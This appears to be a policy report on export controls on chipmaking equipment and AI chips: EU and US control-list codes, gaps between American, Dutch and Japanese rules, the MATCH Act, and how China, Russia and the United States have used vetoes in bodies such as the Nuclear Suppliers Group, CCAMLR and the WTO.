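The EU gave the additional items their own codes so that exporters could distinguish them from items the regimes had agreed on. In the code 3B501, "3" stands for electronics, "B" stands for production and testing equipment, and "5" shows where the control came from. A zero in that position usually means the entry comes from Wassenaar, as in 3B001, the ordinary entry for chipmaking equipment. Other digits refer to missile, nuclear and chemical weapons controls. The 2025 update was the first to include a "500 series", according to Hogan Lovells'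 *EU updates dual-use control list*.

The United States uses different numbers for the same purpose. American codes in the 500s already cover firearms and spacecraft, so the Bureau gave controls shared with partners numbers from 900 to 979. Its numbering is less consistent than the EU's. It put the new controls on etching equipment and lithography masks in the existing entry 3B001, because it thought separate codes would confuse exporters more. An American code with a zero therefore does not always refer to an item that Wassenaar has agreed to control.

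Britain has adopted the European codes although it has left the EU, because Northern Ireland still follows the EU list and the government wanted to avoid different rules on either side of the Irish Sea. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* explains that Britain replaced its three national entries for sensitive emerging technologies with its own 500 series. The change took effect on 16 December 2025, a month after the EU's.

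Britain planned to follow the 2026 update more quickly. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) lists changes agreed in the regimes separately from controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The government based those controls on Britain's "wider international commitments". It laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, and they were due to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

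### Does Article 17(1) allow this?

The wording of Article 17(1) gives some support to the Commission's reading. The article refers to commitments that member states have accepted, and does not expressly require a regime to have changed its list. Governments that supported a proposal in Wassenaar can promise one another to apply it after Russia has blocked it. The Commission has also been open about using its power to adopt such controls. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists these additional commitments among the purposes for which it had used the power, and argues for extending the power for another five years.

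The case against this reading starts from the words "as members". A proposal that Russia blocked creates no commitment under the Arrangement, so the EU states accepted only a promise among themselves. If such a promise is enough, they can authorise the Commission to list almost anything by announcing that they accepted it as Wassenaar members. The article would then do little to limit the Commission's power, although it seems to refer to the regimes for that purpose.

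Another objection is that Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar and so cannot have accepted anything as a member. The Commission glossed over this when it stated that all member states had accepted the commitments "also as members". But if every EU state had to belong to the regime concerned, the ordinary Wassenaar amendments that the Commission has long copied into Annex I would be invalid too. Those amendments bind Cyprus even though it had no part in adopting them.

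The Commission's reading is therefore defensible, but it stretches the article, and the absence of any Wassenaar decision is a much bigger problem for it than the position of Cyprus. All 27 governments approved the policy, which makes it politically secure but does not settle whether it is legal. A government that accepted the controls has little reason to challenge them, but a company that loses a sale because of a 500-series entry might. If a court annulled the entries, member states could put the items back on their national lists under Article 9, but they would lose the uniformity they had sought. The EU could remove the doubt by amending Article 17(1), and the overall evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation, for which the Commission has opened a public consultation, is an opportunity to do so.

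The legal argument also makes the EU dependent on unanimity among its own members. The Commission relied on every member state having accepted the additional controls. If the Commission needs the same assurance each time, a single EU government could keep an item out of the 500 series by withholding its acceptance, much as Russia can keep one off the Wassenaar list. The other governments could still adopt national controls, but those would leave the gap in the internal market that the common list was meant to close.

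## How well do controls agreed outside the regime work?

Plurilateral controls are similar export controls that a chosen group of states adopts outside a regime. Those on chipmaking equipment took effect in the main producing countries sooner than an entry on the Wassenaar control list could have, and they have probably slowed China's production of advanced chips. But the rules differ between countries, few governments outside the group have adopted them, and they depend heavily on US government decisions. Many of these gaps would exist even without Russia's veto, because Wassenaar members have never agreed on which customers to refuse.

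### Speed

A Wassenaar entry takes about nine months from proposal to adoption, and usually longer to reach national law. If it passes only in its third annual round, adoption alone takes 33 months.

| Control | Counted from | Until | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entry that passes in its first round, in EU law | Proposal, March 2023 | EU update, November 2024 | 20 |
| Japan's controls on 23 items | Understanding with the US, January 2023 | In force, July 2023 | 6 |
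| Dutch controls on the newest immersion lithography machines | Understanding with the US, January 2023 | In force, September 2023 | 7 |
| Dutch controls on older immersion machines | Understanding with the US, January 2023 | Licence required, September 2024 | 19 |
| EU-wide controls on the machines in the 2023 Dutch order | Dutch announcement, March 2023 | In force, November 2025 | 32 |

The producing countries acted quickly, but the EU as a whole did not. If Wassenaar had adopted the Dutch text at the first attempt, the text would have reached EU law about a year earlier. The figures for Japan and the Netherlands also leave out the talks before the January 2023 understanding.

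A government acting alone is faster still. *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that some American controls take effect on release, whereas updating the EU list takes about a year.

The delay in restricting older machines weakened the Dutch controls. The 2023 order covered only the newest immersion machines. Chinese firms rushed to buy the older models before the Netherlands required licences for them, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*. They have since used these machines to make more advanced chips than a single exposure would allow, by patterning the same layer several times.

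McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, or 70 per cent of the world total. It had bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

### Gaps between American, Dutch and Japanese rules

McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, compared the three countries' rules as they stood in November 2025.

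| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced machines, to anyone in China | Blocked | Blocked, with broadly the same coverage |
| Older immersion lithography machines | Restricted only for certain Chinese factories | Many sales still permitted |
| Less advanced machines for factories that make advanced chips | All blocked | Only some restricted |
| Servicing of machines in those factories | Blocked | Largely permitted |
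| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most of these companies | Permitted, unless specially designed for a controlled machine |

These differences let Dutch and Japanese companies take business that American ones had to give up. A congressional investigation cited by McGuire found that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, more than tripled their revenue from restricted Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by 50 per cent. Foreign engineers also kept working at SMIC and Huawei sites, and McGuire thought China probably could not keep its immersion machines running without ASML's help.

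Wolf (2023) had predicted much of this in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*. He told Congress in May 2023 that Dutch and Japanese firms would still be able to sell China goods and services that American competitors could not, because the Dutch and Japanese governments had narrower legal powers.

The United States could have closed some of the gaps itself. Its foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and almost every chipmaking machine contains a chip made with that technology. When the United States widened the rule in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and continued to urge them to tighten their own controls.

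Consensus in Wassenaar would have closed few of these gaps, because each member would still have decided which sales to approve. Adding an item to the control list would not have obliged ASML to withdraw its engineers, or stopped Japanese firms from selling ordinary components to Chinese toolmakers. The three governments disagreed about how far to restrict China, and they would have brought that disagreement into the regime.

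### What China has bought and what it can make

China bought more foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024 than any other country. The three leading American toolmakers sold it more than $20 billion worth, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. ASML has since become less dependent on China, which provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The company expects about 20 per cent in 2026. Controls may explain part of the fall, but so may earlier stockpiling and growth in other markets.

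Total spending is a poor measure of whether the controls failed, because they were never meant to stop China from making ordinary chips. McGuire cited a projection that China's share of world production of ordinary chips would rise from 34 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2027. He was more worried about five factories that are now under comprehensive American controls. They were among the top 30 customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024, though some of those sales may have come before the buyer was placed under the controls.

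As of November 2025, China could not mass-produce logic chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation. Its best factories were three generations behind the world's leaders, up from two in 2019. Its best AI chips had about a fifth of the processing power of the best American ones, and that share would fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027 if the companies followed their published plans. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from another think tank, IAPS, also concludes that the controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips.

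Controls agreed outside the regime are only partly responsible for China's difficulty in making 5-nanometre chips. The main obstacle is its lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch have withheld since 2019, at Washington's request, under an ordinary entry on the Wassenaar control list.

The newer controls have made it harder for China to expand and improve its 7-nanometre production, but the stockpiled machines and continued servicing have weakened that effect. Nobody has measured the two effects separately. According to Wolf, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security lacked the resources in 2023 to evaluate properly whether any of its controls worked.

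### National lists and countries outside the group

When Wassenaar stalled, each EU government had to decide for itself what to add to its control list. By March 2024 governments were updating their lists with little coordination, according to Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (2024).

The European Commission worried that differing national control lists would let exporters go through whichever country had the weakest one. It recommended that governments share their draft lists before adopting them, but doing so is voluntary, according to EU Reporter's *EU bolsters economic security with new recommendation on export controls*.

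The common EU list of November 2025 reduced the differences between members' national controls but did not end them. The Commission's July 2026 compilation of national lists, as summarised by Global Sanctions, contained three. Finland's list covered high-performance chips and the computers that use them, the Dutch list covered only chipmaking equipment, and Spain's ranged from quantum computers to surveillance systems and ammonium nitrate. Some of this variation is harmless, since a country has little need to control what nobody there makes. Differences in controls on finished chips matter more, because traders can move chips around the EU much more easily than manufacturers can move factories.

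Russia's veto caused this problem more directly than it caused the gaps between American, Dutch and Japanese policy, because the EU would normally have added a Wassenaar amendment to its common list.

Countries outside Wassenaar copy its control lists, but so far they have shown little sign of copying plurilateral ones. All 14 countries that qualified for the American licence exemption in December 2024 were Wassenaar members. Taiwan, which is not a member, agreed to align its controls with America's, but in a trade agreement that also offered it better access to the American market. According to Just Security, the agreement requires Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

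A non-member that bases its list on the EU's could adopt the additional items without any such bargain. But the separate 500-series codes make them easy to leave out, and a government that wants good relations with Beijing might do so. SIPRI points out that regime controls apply to all countries alike and rest on shared security aims, and warns that widespread controls against particular states could damage the legitimacy of the regimes and of export controls in general. The neutral wording of the Dutch and EU entries reduces that risk but does not remove it.

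### The coalition against Russia

States can impose controls together outside the regimes when they agree on the adversary, as they did against Russia in 2022. Thirty-eight countries, including Taiwan, joined in restricting exports to Russia and Belarus. Wolf called the coalition "effectively a fifth export control regime." He thought it far more effective than American extraterritorial rules alone would have been, because it also covered goods made without American technology. The coalition gave companies in those countries less reason to remove American parts from their products.

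The coalition avoided most of the problems that slowed the controls on China. Its members had a common purpose, the United States exempted partners that adopted similar rules, and governments could act under their sanctions laws. Wolf said that by May 2023 little was left to control except basic commercial goods.

Enforcement was much weaker. Russia continued to obtain Western chips for its weapons, and *The power of control*, from the European think tank ECFR, cites the Kh-101 cruise missile as an example. Intermediaries in other countries could buy ordinary components and resell them. Adding those components to the Wassenaar list would not have stopped this trade, since many intermediaries operate in non-member countries.

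Large machines are easier to track than AI chips, which smugglers can hide in ordinary cargo. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine has more than 100,000 parts, takes three Boeing 747s to deliver, and needs regular maintenance. The coalition's experience is therefore a better guide to controls on AI chips than to controls on the machines that make them.

### Smuggling and domestic substitutes

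Export controls have not kept all AI chips out of China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with its chips into the country (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Chinese companies can also rent the chips over the internet from data centres in other countries, so no hardware has to cross the Chinese border. A control approved by all 42 Wassenaar members would face both problems.

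Any effective control also encourages the buyer to make the item at home. Chinese toolmakers' share of their domestic market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, to 14 per cent. A factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no better than the 90-nanometre generation, which dates from 2004, but the weakness is mainly in lithography. Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

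Foreign competitors are a different kind of substitute, one that governments can limit. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that American restrictions have pushed Chinese factories to replace American machines with machines from China and third countries. Closer alignment among supplier countries would reduce third-country sales, but it might make Chinese factories more eager to develop their own machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes the same point about limits on his company's sales, though he has an obvious interest in those sales.

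A ban on servicing would probably reduce China's chip output without stopping it, though this is uncertain too. Some experts told ChinaTalk that China's most advanced machines would stop working within a year without foreign support. But ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers in China, who could go to work for the factories. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers in lithography machines, though at least one Chinese company makes possible substitutes.

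### Dependence on Washington

Wassenaar entries are durable because removing one takes consensus. A national control lasts only as long as its government wants it. The additional items on the EU list are harder to remove than national controls because no member state can delete them alone.

The Biden administration updated its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024. ChinaTalk found no substantive update after December 2024, and noted that the Trump administration had considered relaxing the controls. The Trump administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. A Wassenaar listing would not have prevented these sales, but they make it harder for Washington to ask allies to give up their own sales to China.

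The United States tightened its rules again on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the commercial recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

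Exporters now also need a licence to send the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting conditions. None of the five countries belongs to Wassenaar. The Bureau warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls. The rule took effect on publication, far faster than any regime could act, but it is a unilateral measure that the United States could withdraw on its own. The same document formally rescinded the previous administration's worldwide framework for AI chips, which the government had never enforced.

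The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) is meant to make the controls harder to reverse and to put more pressure on allies. As drafted in March, it would give countries that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American restrictions, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their machines. The draft covers every immersion lithography machine "regardless of overlay" (how precisely the machine aligns a chip's layers), which would remove the Dutch threshold of 1.5 nanometres. An ally that adopted equivalent rules could escape the American ones, but the Commerce Department would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

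Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the sponsors have since removed some of the bill's restrictions after objections from allies and American companies, but kept the countrywide limit on immersion machines. Under the version discussed in early December, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which the earlier text would have banned.

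On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the MATCH Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track exported AI chips. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December.

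The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American territory. Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in December. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk.

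China has also prepared for such laws. Regulations it issued in April 2026 let it forbid foreign companies in China from obeying foreign rules that it considers improperly extraterritorial. ASML could then break Chinese law by obeying American law. Just Security argues that the Netherlands could avoid this conflict by matching the controls itself, because ASML would then be following Dutch law. China could still retaliate against the Netherlands in other ways.

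American pressure of this kind has failed before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that allies are less likely to resist this time, because they have negotiated over chipmaking equipment for years and the bill threatens particular companies more than it threatens national security. It also expects the Trump administration to do only the minimum required to enforce the law, which would leave some of the current gaps open.

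## How have China and other powers used vetoes in other international bodies?

China has mostly used its vetoes selectively. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has kept India out but has let the control lists grow. In the commission that manages Antarctic fishing, it has blocked most proposed marine reserves but agreed to a very large one in 2016, after the sponsors made room for krill fishing. Russia and the United States have sometimes stopped a body from working altogether. Russia ended a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal court until it had too few judges to hear a case. In both cases, other governments set up substitutes that do part of the original job.

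### China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China has joined only one of the four export control regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its conduct there since 2004 is the closest evidence of how it might behave in a body that controls sensitive technology. China's best-known veto there concerned India, which has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

When India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, it could already buy reactors and fuel. The group had exempted it in 2008 from the rule requiring international safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016). China voiced doubts late in the exemption talks but did not block the exemption. Membership would have given India prestige and a vote, which it could have used to keep out Pakistan.

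*Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball, 2016) reported that the members reached no consensus at their plenary in Seoul that June, despite hard lobbying by the American and Indian governments. In an interview published by China's Foreign Ministry, the ministry's arms control chief, Wang Qun, treated India's bid as a general question about countries outside the NPT. *India, the NSG, and the Chinese Impasse* (2016), from the Indian defence institute IDSA, lists two further Chinese arguments, that India's membership should be linked to Pakistan's and that admitting India would upset the strategic balance in South Asia. The institute found all of them questionable.

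Other members besides China also held up India's admission. *This Round At Nuclear Club NSG To China, No Breakthrough For India* (NDTV, 2016) cites Indian government sources as saying that 38 of the 48 members favoured India and that nine countries besides China had raised questions about the membership criteria. The Hindu reported that Brazil and Turkey wanted the group to settle those criteria first, and also mentioned Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. Some of these states might have given way without China, as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand did over the 2008 exemption.

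India joined the other three regimes: the missile regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Turkey belong to all three and let India in, while China belongs to none of them. This suggests that China's objection was decisive in the nuclear group, although the four states may have applied a stricter standard there because the NPT matters more in that group.

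China seems to have wanted equal treatment for Pakistan, its close partner. Krepon (2016), in *Club Membership*, wrote that China's promotion of Pakistan's candidacy had muddied the discussion, and that hardly any other government seemed enthusiastic about it. China proposed that the group agree on criteria for all countries outside the NPT before considering particular applicants. This left room for a compromise, since criteria that fitted both countries could have let both in. The members discussed common criteria in Vienna that November but never agreed on any. India's supporters did not set up another body, and India kept its exemption and went on buying nuclear technology through agreements with individual suppliers.

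China's reactor sales to Pakistan show a different weakness in the group. Its guidelines forbid members to sell reactors to countries that, like Pakistan, do not accept international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, but exempt deals made before the supplier joined. When China joined, it had built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and had agreed to build a second. It later supplied two more at Chashma and two larger ones near Karachi, arguing that earlier agreements covered them, which the United States disputed. All four started up between 2016 and 2022, under international safeguards, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

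China did not need a veto to do this, because the guidelines leave each government to license its own exports. The other members could only complain. When they admitted China, they gained its commitment to the guidelines but no way to enforce it, and they gave China a say over other countries' applications to join.

China has nevertheless let much of the group's ordinary work go ahead. The members admitted Croatia, Iceland, Mexico and Serbia between 2005 and 2013, tightened their rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, and completed a long review of their control lists in 2013. They added three heavy-water processes in 2023. China could have stopped any of these decisions, but it already has nuclear weapons and loses little when the technology becomes harder for others to buy. China may also have blocked proposals that the group never made public.

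### China and Russia in the Antarctic fisheries commission

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean. Its members, 26 countries and the European Union, decide matters of substance by consensus. Unlike the export control regimes, it publishes reports of its meetings, which often name the members that objected and give their reasons.

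*Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR* (Goldsworthy, 2022) tracked the proposals that members had submitted since 1982. Members adopted most of them, usually after amendments and within two meetings. They agreed most readily on compliance, general fishing matters and the krill fishery. They adopted no proposal specifically on the effects of climate change, and had great difficulty agreeing on marine reserves.

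In 2009 CCAMLR's members committed to a system of reserves across the Southern Ocean. They have since created only two, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026), published after the latest meeting.

| Proposed protection | First proposed | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Orkney Islands, 94,000 km² | 2009 | Agreed in 2009 |
| Ross Sea, 1.55 million km² as adopted | 2011 | Agreed in 2016, for 35 years |
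| East Antarctica, originally 1.9 million km² | 2011 | Not agreed |
| Waters exposed by collapsing ice shelves | 2011 | Agreed in 2016 as temporary areas for research |
| Weddell Sea | 2016 | Not agreed |
| Antarctic Peninsula | 2018 | Not agreed |
| Cosmonauts Sea, 127,000 km² (China's proposal) | 2026 | Not agreed |

The Ross Sea reserve is the best-documented case of China and Russia giving up a veto. *Reaching consensus for conserving the global commons* (Brooks, Crowder and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the negotiations from meeting reports, five years of observation and interviews with delegates of every member state.

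The United States and New Zealand submitted a joint plan for a Ross Sea reserve in 2012. Half of the members raised concerns about that plan or the one for East Antarctica, and Russia and China made about half of the critical interventions. In 2013 the sponsors cut the Ross Sea reserve by about 40 per cent, and 20 states then supported it. But by then Russia had questioned whether the commission had the legal power to create reserves at all, and changing the boundaries could not resolve that objection.

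Relations worsened after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. More than half of the people Brooks and colleagues interviewed that year said that tension between Russia and the United States strongly influenced the talks. Russian delegates said they could not negotiate. By the end of the 2014 meeting, only Russia and China still opposed the Ross Sea plan.

China dropped its opposition before Russia did. On the last morning of the 2015 meeting, the sponsors presented a version with a krill fishing zone of about 322,000 square kilometres, which they had worked out with China. Some delegates also credited the high-level meetings between the American and Chinese governments before that year's Paris climate agreement. Russia was then the only member still opposed. In 2016 it obtained more toothfish fishing in a research zone inside the reserve and the opening of some closed areas outside it. John Kerry,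 the US secretary of state, pressed his Russian counterparts throughout the year. Russia also had its own reasons to want an agreement, because it was chairing the meeting and President Putin had declared 2017 a Year of Ecology.

The members also bargained over how long the reserve would last. The sponsors had asked for 50 years, and China and Japan for 20. They settled on 35, after which the reserve will end unless every member agrees to continue it. So although China and Russia allowed the reserve to be created, either can veto its renewal. The concessions also left some of the areas with the most wildlife outside the reserve.

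The same approach has not worked since. Goldsworthy notes that sponsors of the remaining proposals have offered fishing zones and accepted expiry dates, but China and Russia still refuse. She suggests that both think the commission should manage fisheries, not create large reserves to protect wildlife. The Ross Sea reserve also harmed Russian fishing interests, which may have made Russia less willing to agree to another.

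The two countries' reasons differ somewhat. China's opposition reflects where it fishes now and where it hopes to fish. In a dispute over cutting the fins off sharks, for example, it argued that sharks caught by accident lawfully belonged to the fishermen. According to Goldsworthy, Russia uses its vote as a bargaining chip to keep its vessels fishing. In 2020 New Zealand reported that one of its patrol aircraft had seen a Russian ship, the *Palmer*, apparently fishing in a closed area about 800 nautical miles from its declared position. Russia blocked a proposal to add the ship to the commission's list of illegal vessels. The other members acquiesced, and Goldsworthy assumes they feared Russia would otherwise veto their own plans to fish.

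Even so, neither country has stopped all of the commission's work. In 2021 the members extended a rule on krill fishing, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Efforts to Expand Southern Ocean Protections Stall at CCAMLR* (2021). The Independent reported new krill protections in 2022, when the American delegation blamed Russia for that year's disagreements. Russia and China vetoed all three large reserves in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025), but the members still agreed to publish a list of vessels operating in the Southern Ocean. *The Antarctic Deadlock*, from ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, describes this as modest but meaningful.

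Rules with an expiry date have fared worse. Dialogue Earth's *Fishing rows leave Antarctic protections dead in the water* explains that the main krill fishing grounds have had a yearly catch limit of 620,000 tonnes since 2000. A separate rule spread that catch over several areas so that ships would not take it all near the penguins and whales of the Antarctic Peninsula. That rule lapsed in 2024 because the members could not agree to renew it. ICAS's *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates* reports that China and Russia had withheld consensus. The overall limit had no expiry date and stayed in force.

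In October 2026 China proposed a reserve of its own. It would allow krill fishing during part of every year and expire after 20 years, according to documents Walters obtained for *China proposes its own Antarctic marine protected area* (2026). China also asked for changes to the general rules on reserves. *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) found that these mirror changes Russia had sought. The meeting ended without a new reserve for the tenth year running. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) reports that supporters of the reserves were somewhat encouraged by China's proposal and by an agreement to hold extra talks about the Peninsula before the 2027 meeting. A less hopeful reading is that China has used ten years of deadlock to bring other members closer to its own idea of a reserve.

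The majority has responded by negotiating and making its proposals smaller. By 2014 the sponsors of the East Antarctic reserve had offered to cut it to about a million square kilometres, but the proposal still failed, as The Moscow Times' *Russia and China Thwart Dream for Marine Sanctuary in Antarctica* (2014) reported. If the other members barred only their own ships from fishing there, they would leave more krill for Chinese and Russian ships, so the reserve would protect little.

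Other members obstruct too. Argentina opposed trade measures against illegal fishing from 2007 until 2014, when the EU gave up on them. Argentina thought the commission had no right to impose such measures on countries outside it. Japan joined China in resisting the rule on sharks. Goldsworthy found that Argentina and Japan did more than China or Russia to look for alternatives.

### The UN panel on North Korea

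Russia's veto was more complete because it ended the UN Security Council's North Korea panel after 15 years. The Council set up the panel in 2009, and its eight experts investigated how North Korea evaded sanctions and reported their findings to it. Renewing their mandate each year took a resolution, which needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and which any of the five permanent members, including Russia, China and the United States, can veto.

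Russia and China voted for every major round of UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017, and then for the yearly renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. At times they also protected themselves from the panel's findings, as when China held up the official release of a report in 2011. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained. The panel therefore closed at the end of April.

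By then Russia was using North Korean ammunition and missiles in Ukraine, and the panel had begun to investigate the trade. That is most likely why Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Russia said it would agree to renew the panel if the Council reviewed the sanctions regularly and gave them an expiry date. The United States and its allies refused, since Russia could then have vetoed the sanctions' renewal as well. The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date, and the United States, Britain or France can veto any attempt by Russia to lift them.

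In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a substitute for the UN panel. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, and no Russian or Chinese expert could delay or soften it. But the UN panel had included experts from both countries, and its findings carried weight with governments that distrust Washington. The new team also has no UN mandate, so it can't invoke other states' duty to cooperate with a UN inquiry.

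### The Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process is a scheme to keep conflict diamonds out of trade. Since 2003 its members have certified their exports of rough diamonds and refused to trade them with non-members. They make decisions by consensus. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that rebel movements sell to fund wars against legitimate governments, as in Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. This definition excludes diamonds that a state sells to fund an invasion.

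Russia mines roughly a third of the world's diamonds, mostly through the partly state-owned company Alrosa. In 2022 Ukraine and several Western members wanted the Kimberley Process to discuss whether those diamonds were funding the war. Russia objected to putting this on the agenda, with support from Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali. Russia wanted to keep selling certified diamonds, and there is no public sign that it offered anything in return. It benefited from the deadlock, which left the existing definition of conflict diamonds in place.

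The G7 countries and the EU bypassed the Kimberley Process with import bans. In January 2024 they stopped buying diamonds directly from Russia, and in March they began extending the ban to Russian stones cut in other countries. The second step was much harder because most of the world's diamonds pass through Indian workshops, where stones of different origin can mix. The plan to trace diamonds through Antwerp angered Botswana, Angola and Namibia, which feared extra costs on their exports. The EU postponed its compulsory tracing scheme more than once. The Kimberley Process still certifies Russian diamonds, and countries outside the ban can buy them.

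### The American block on the Appellate Body

The United States has used the same kind of power in the World Trade Organization (WTO). A government that loses a trade dispute before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear each case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked a judge's second term in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. Judges left as their terms ended, and by December 2019 only one remained, so the body could not take new cases.

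The vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body let a government that loses a case block the ruling by appealing. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has too few members to hear one. The United States appealed in this way in January 2023, after China and others had won rulings against American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, especially by limiting American duties on goods sold below their normal price, and that they missed their deadlines. Several administrations of both parties had made similar complaints, and some other members thought they were partly fair. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted principles that addressed many of the complaints. The United States rejected the text as inadequate and did not say what would satisfy it. The Biden administration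 continued the block. Well over 100 members have repeatedly asked to start filling the seats, and the United States has refused each time.

China and the EU responded by setting up an interim appeal arrangement in 2020 with Canada, Brazil, Australia and others. The founders promised in advance to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. They did not need American consent, because an existing WTO rule lets the two sides in a dispute agree to arbitration. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, when the arrangement covered 57 of the WTO's 166 members, counting each EU country.

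In July 2025, arbitrators under the interim appeal arrangement used by some WTO members ruled largely for the EU in a case about Chinese courts, which had stopped companies from pursuing patent claims abroad. China has no veto over such rulings and had agreed beforehand to be bound by them, which is evidence that it will sometimes accept an institution that can decide against it. But as the world's largest exporter, China gains a lot from enforceable trade rules, and losing a patent case does not threaten its security. The arrangement also cannot help a government in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined.

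### When a veto holder blocks, bargains or cooperates

The table compares the main disputes.

| Body and blocker | What the blocker probably wanted | Did it trade? | Response of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group: China | Equal treatment for Pakistan | Proposed common criteria; no deal | India stayed out but kept its exemption |
| CCAMLR: China and Russia | Access to krill and toothfish | Yes, over the Ross Sea; not since | Smaller proposals and more talks |
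| North Korea panel: Russia | An end to scrutiny, and sanctions that expire | Named a price; the others refused | Monitoring team of 11 governments |
| Kimberley Process: Russia | Continued sales of certified diamonds | No sign of it | Import bans by the G7 and EU |
| Appellate Body: United States | Judges with less power over American duties | Named no price | Appeal arrangement without the United States |

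Six bodies, counting Wassenaar, are too few to establish a rule, and people remember these because somebody blocked something important, while a body in which China agreed to everything would attract little attention. CCAMLR is the only one for which anyone has compared the blocked proposals with those that passed, and most proposals passed. The motives for the vetoes are also partly guesswork. None of the six bodies runs a joint project to build a technology that its members regard as decisive for their security, so China might behave better or worse in an AI consortium than it has in any of them.

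With those limits in mind, hostility between governments does not reliably predict on its own whether a member will block a decision. Russia agreed to the Ross Sea reserve two years after it annexed Crimea, and the United States disabled the Appellate Body against the wishes of its closest allies. The blocker's stake in the particular decision seems to matter more, and compromise is difficult when a member sees a proposal as an accusation. Russia refused to compromise when the subject was its own ship, diamonds or arms purchases.

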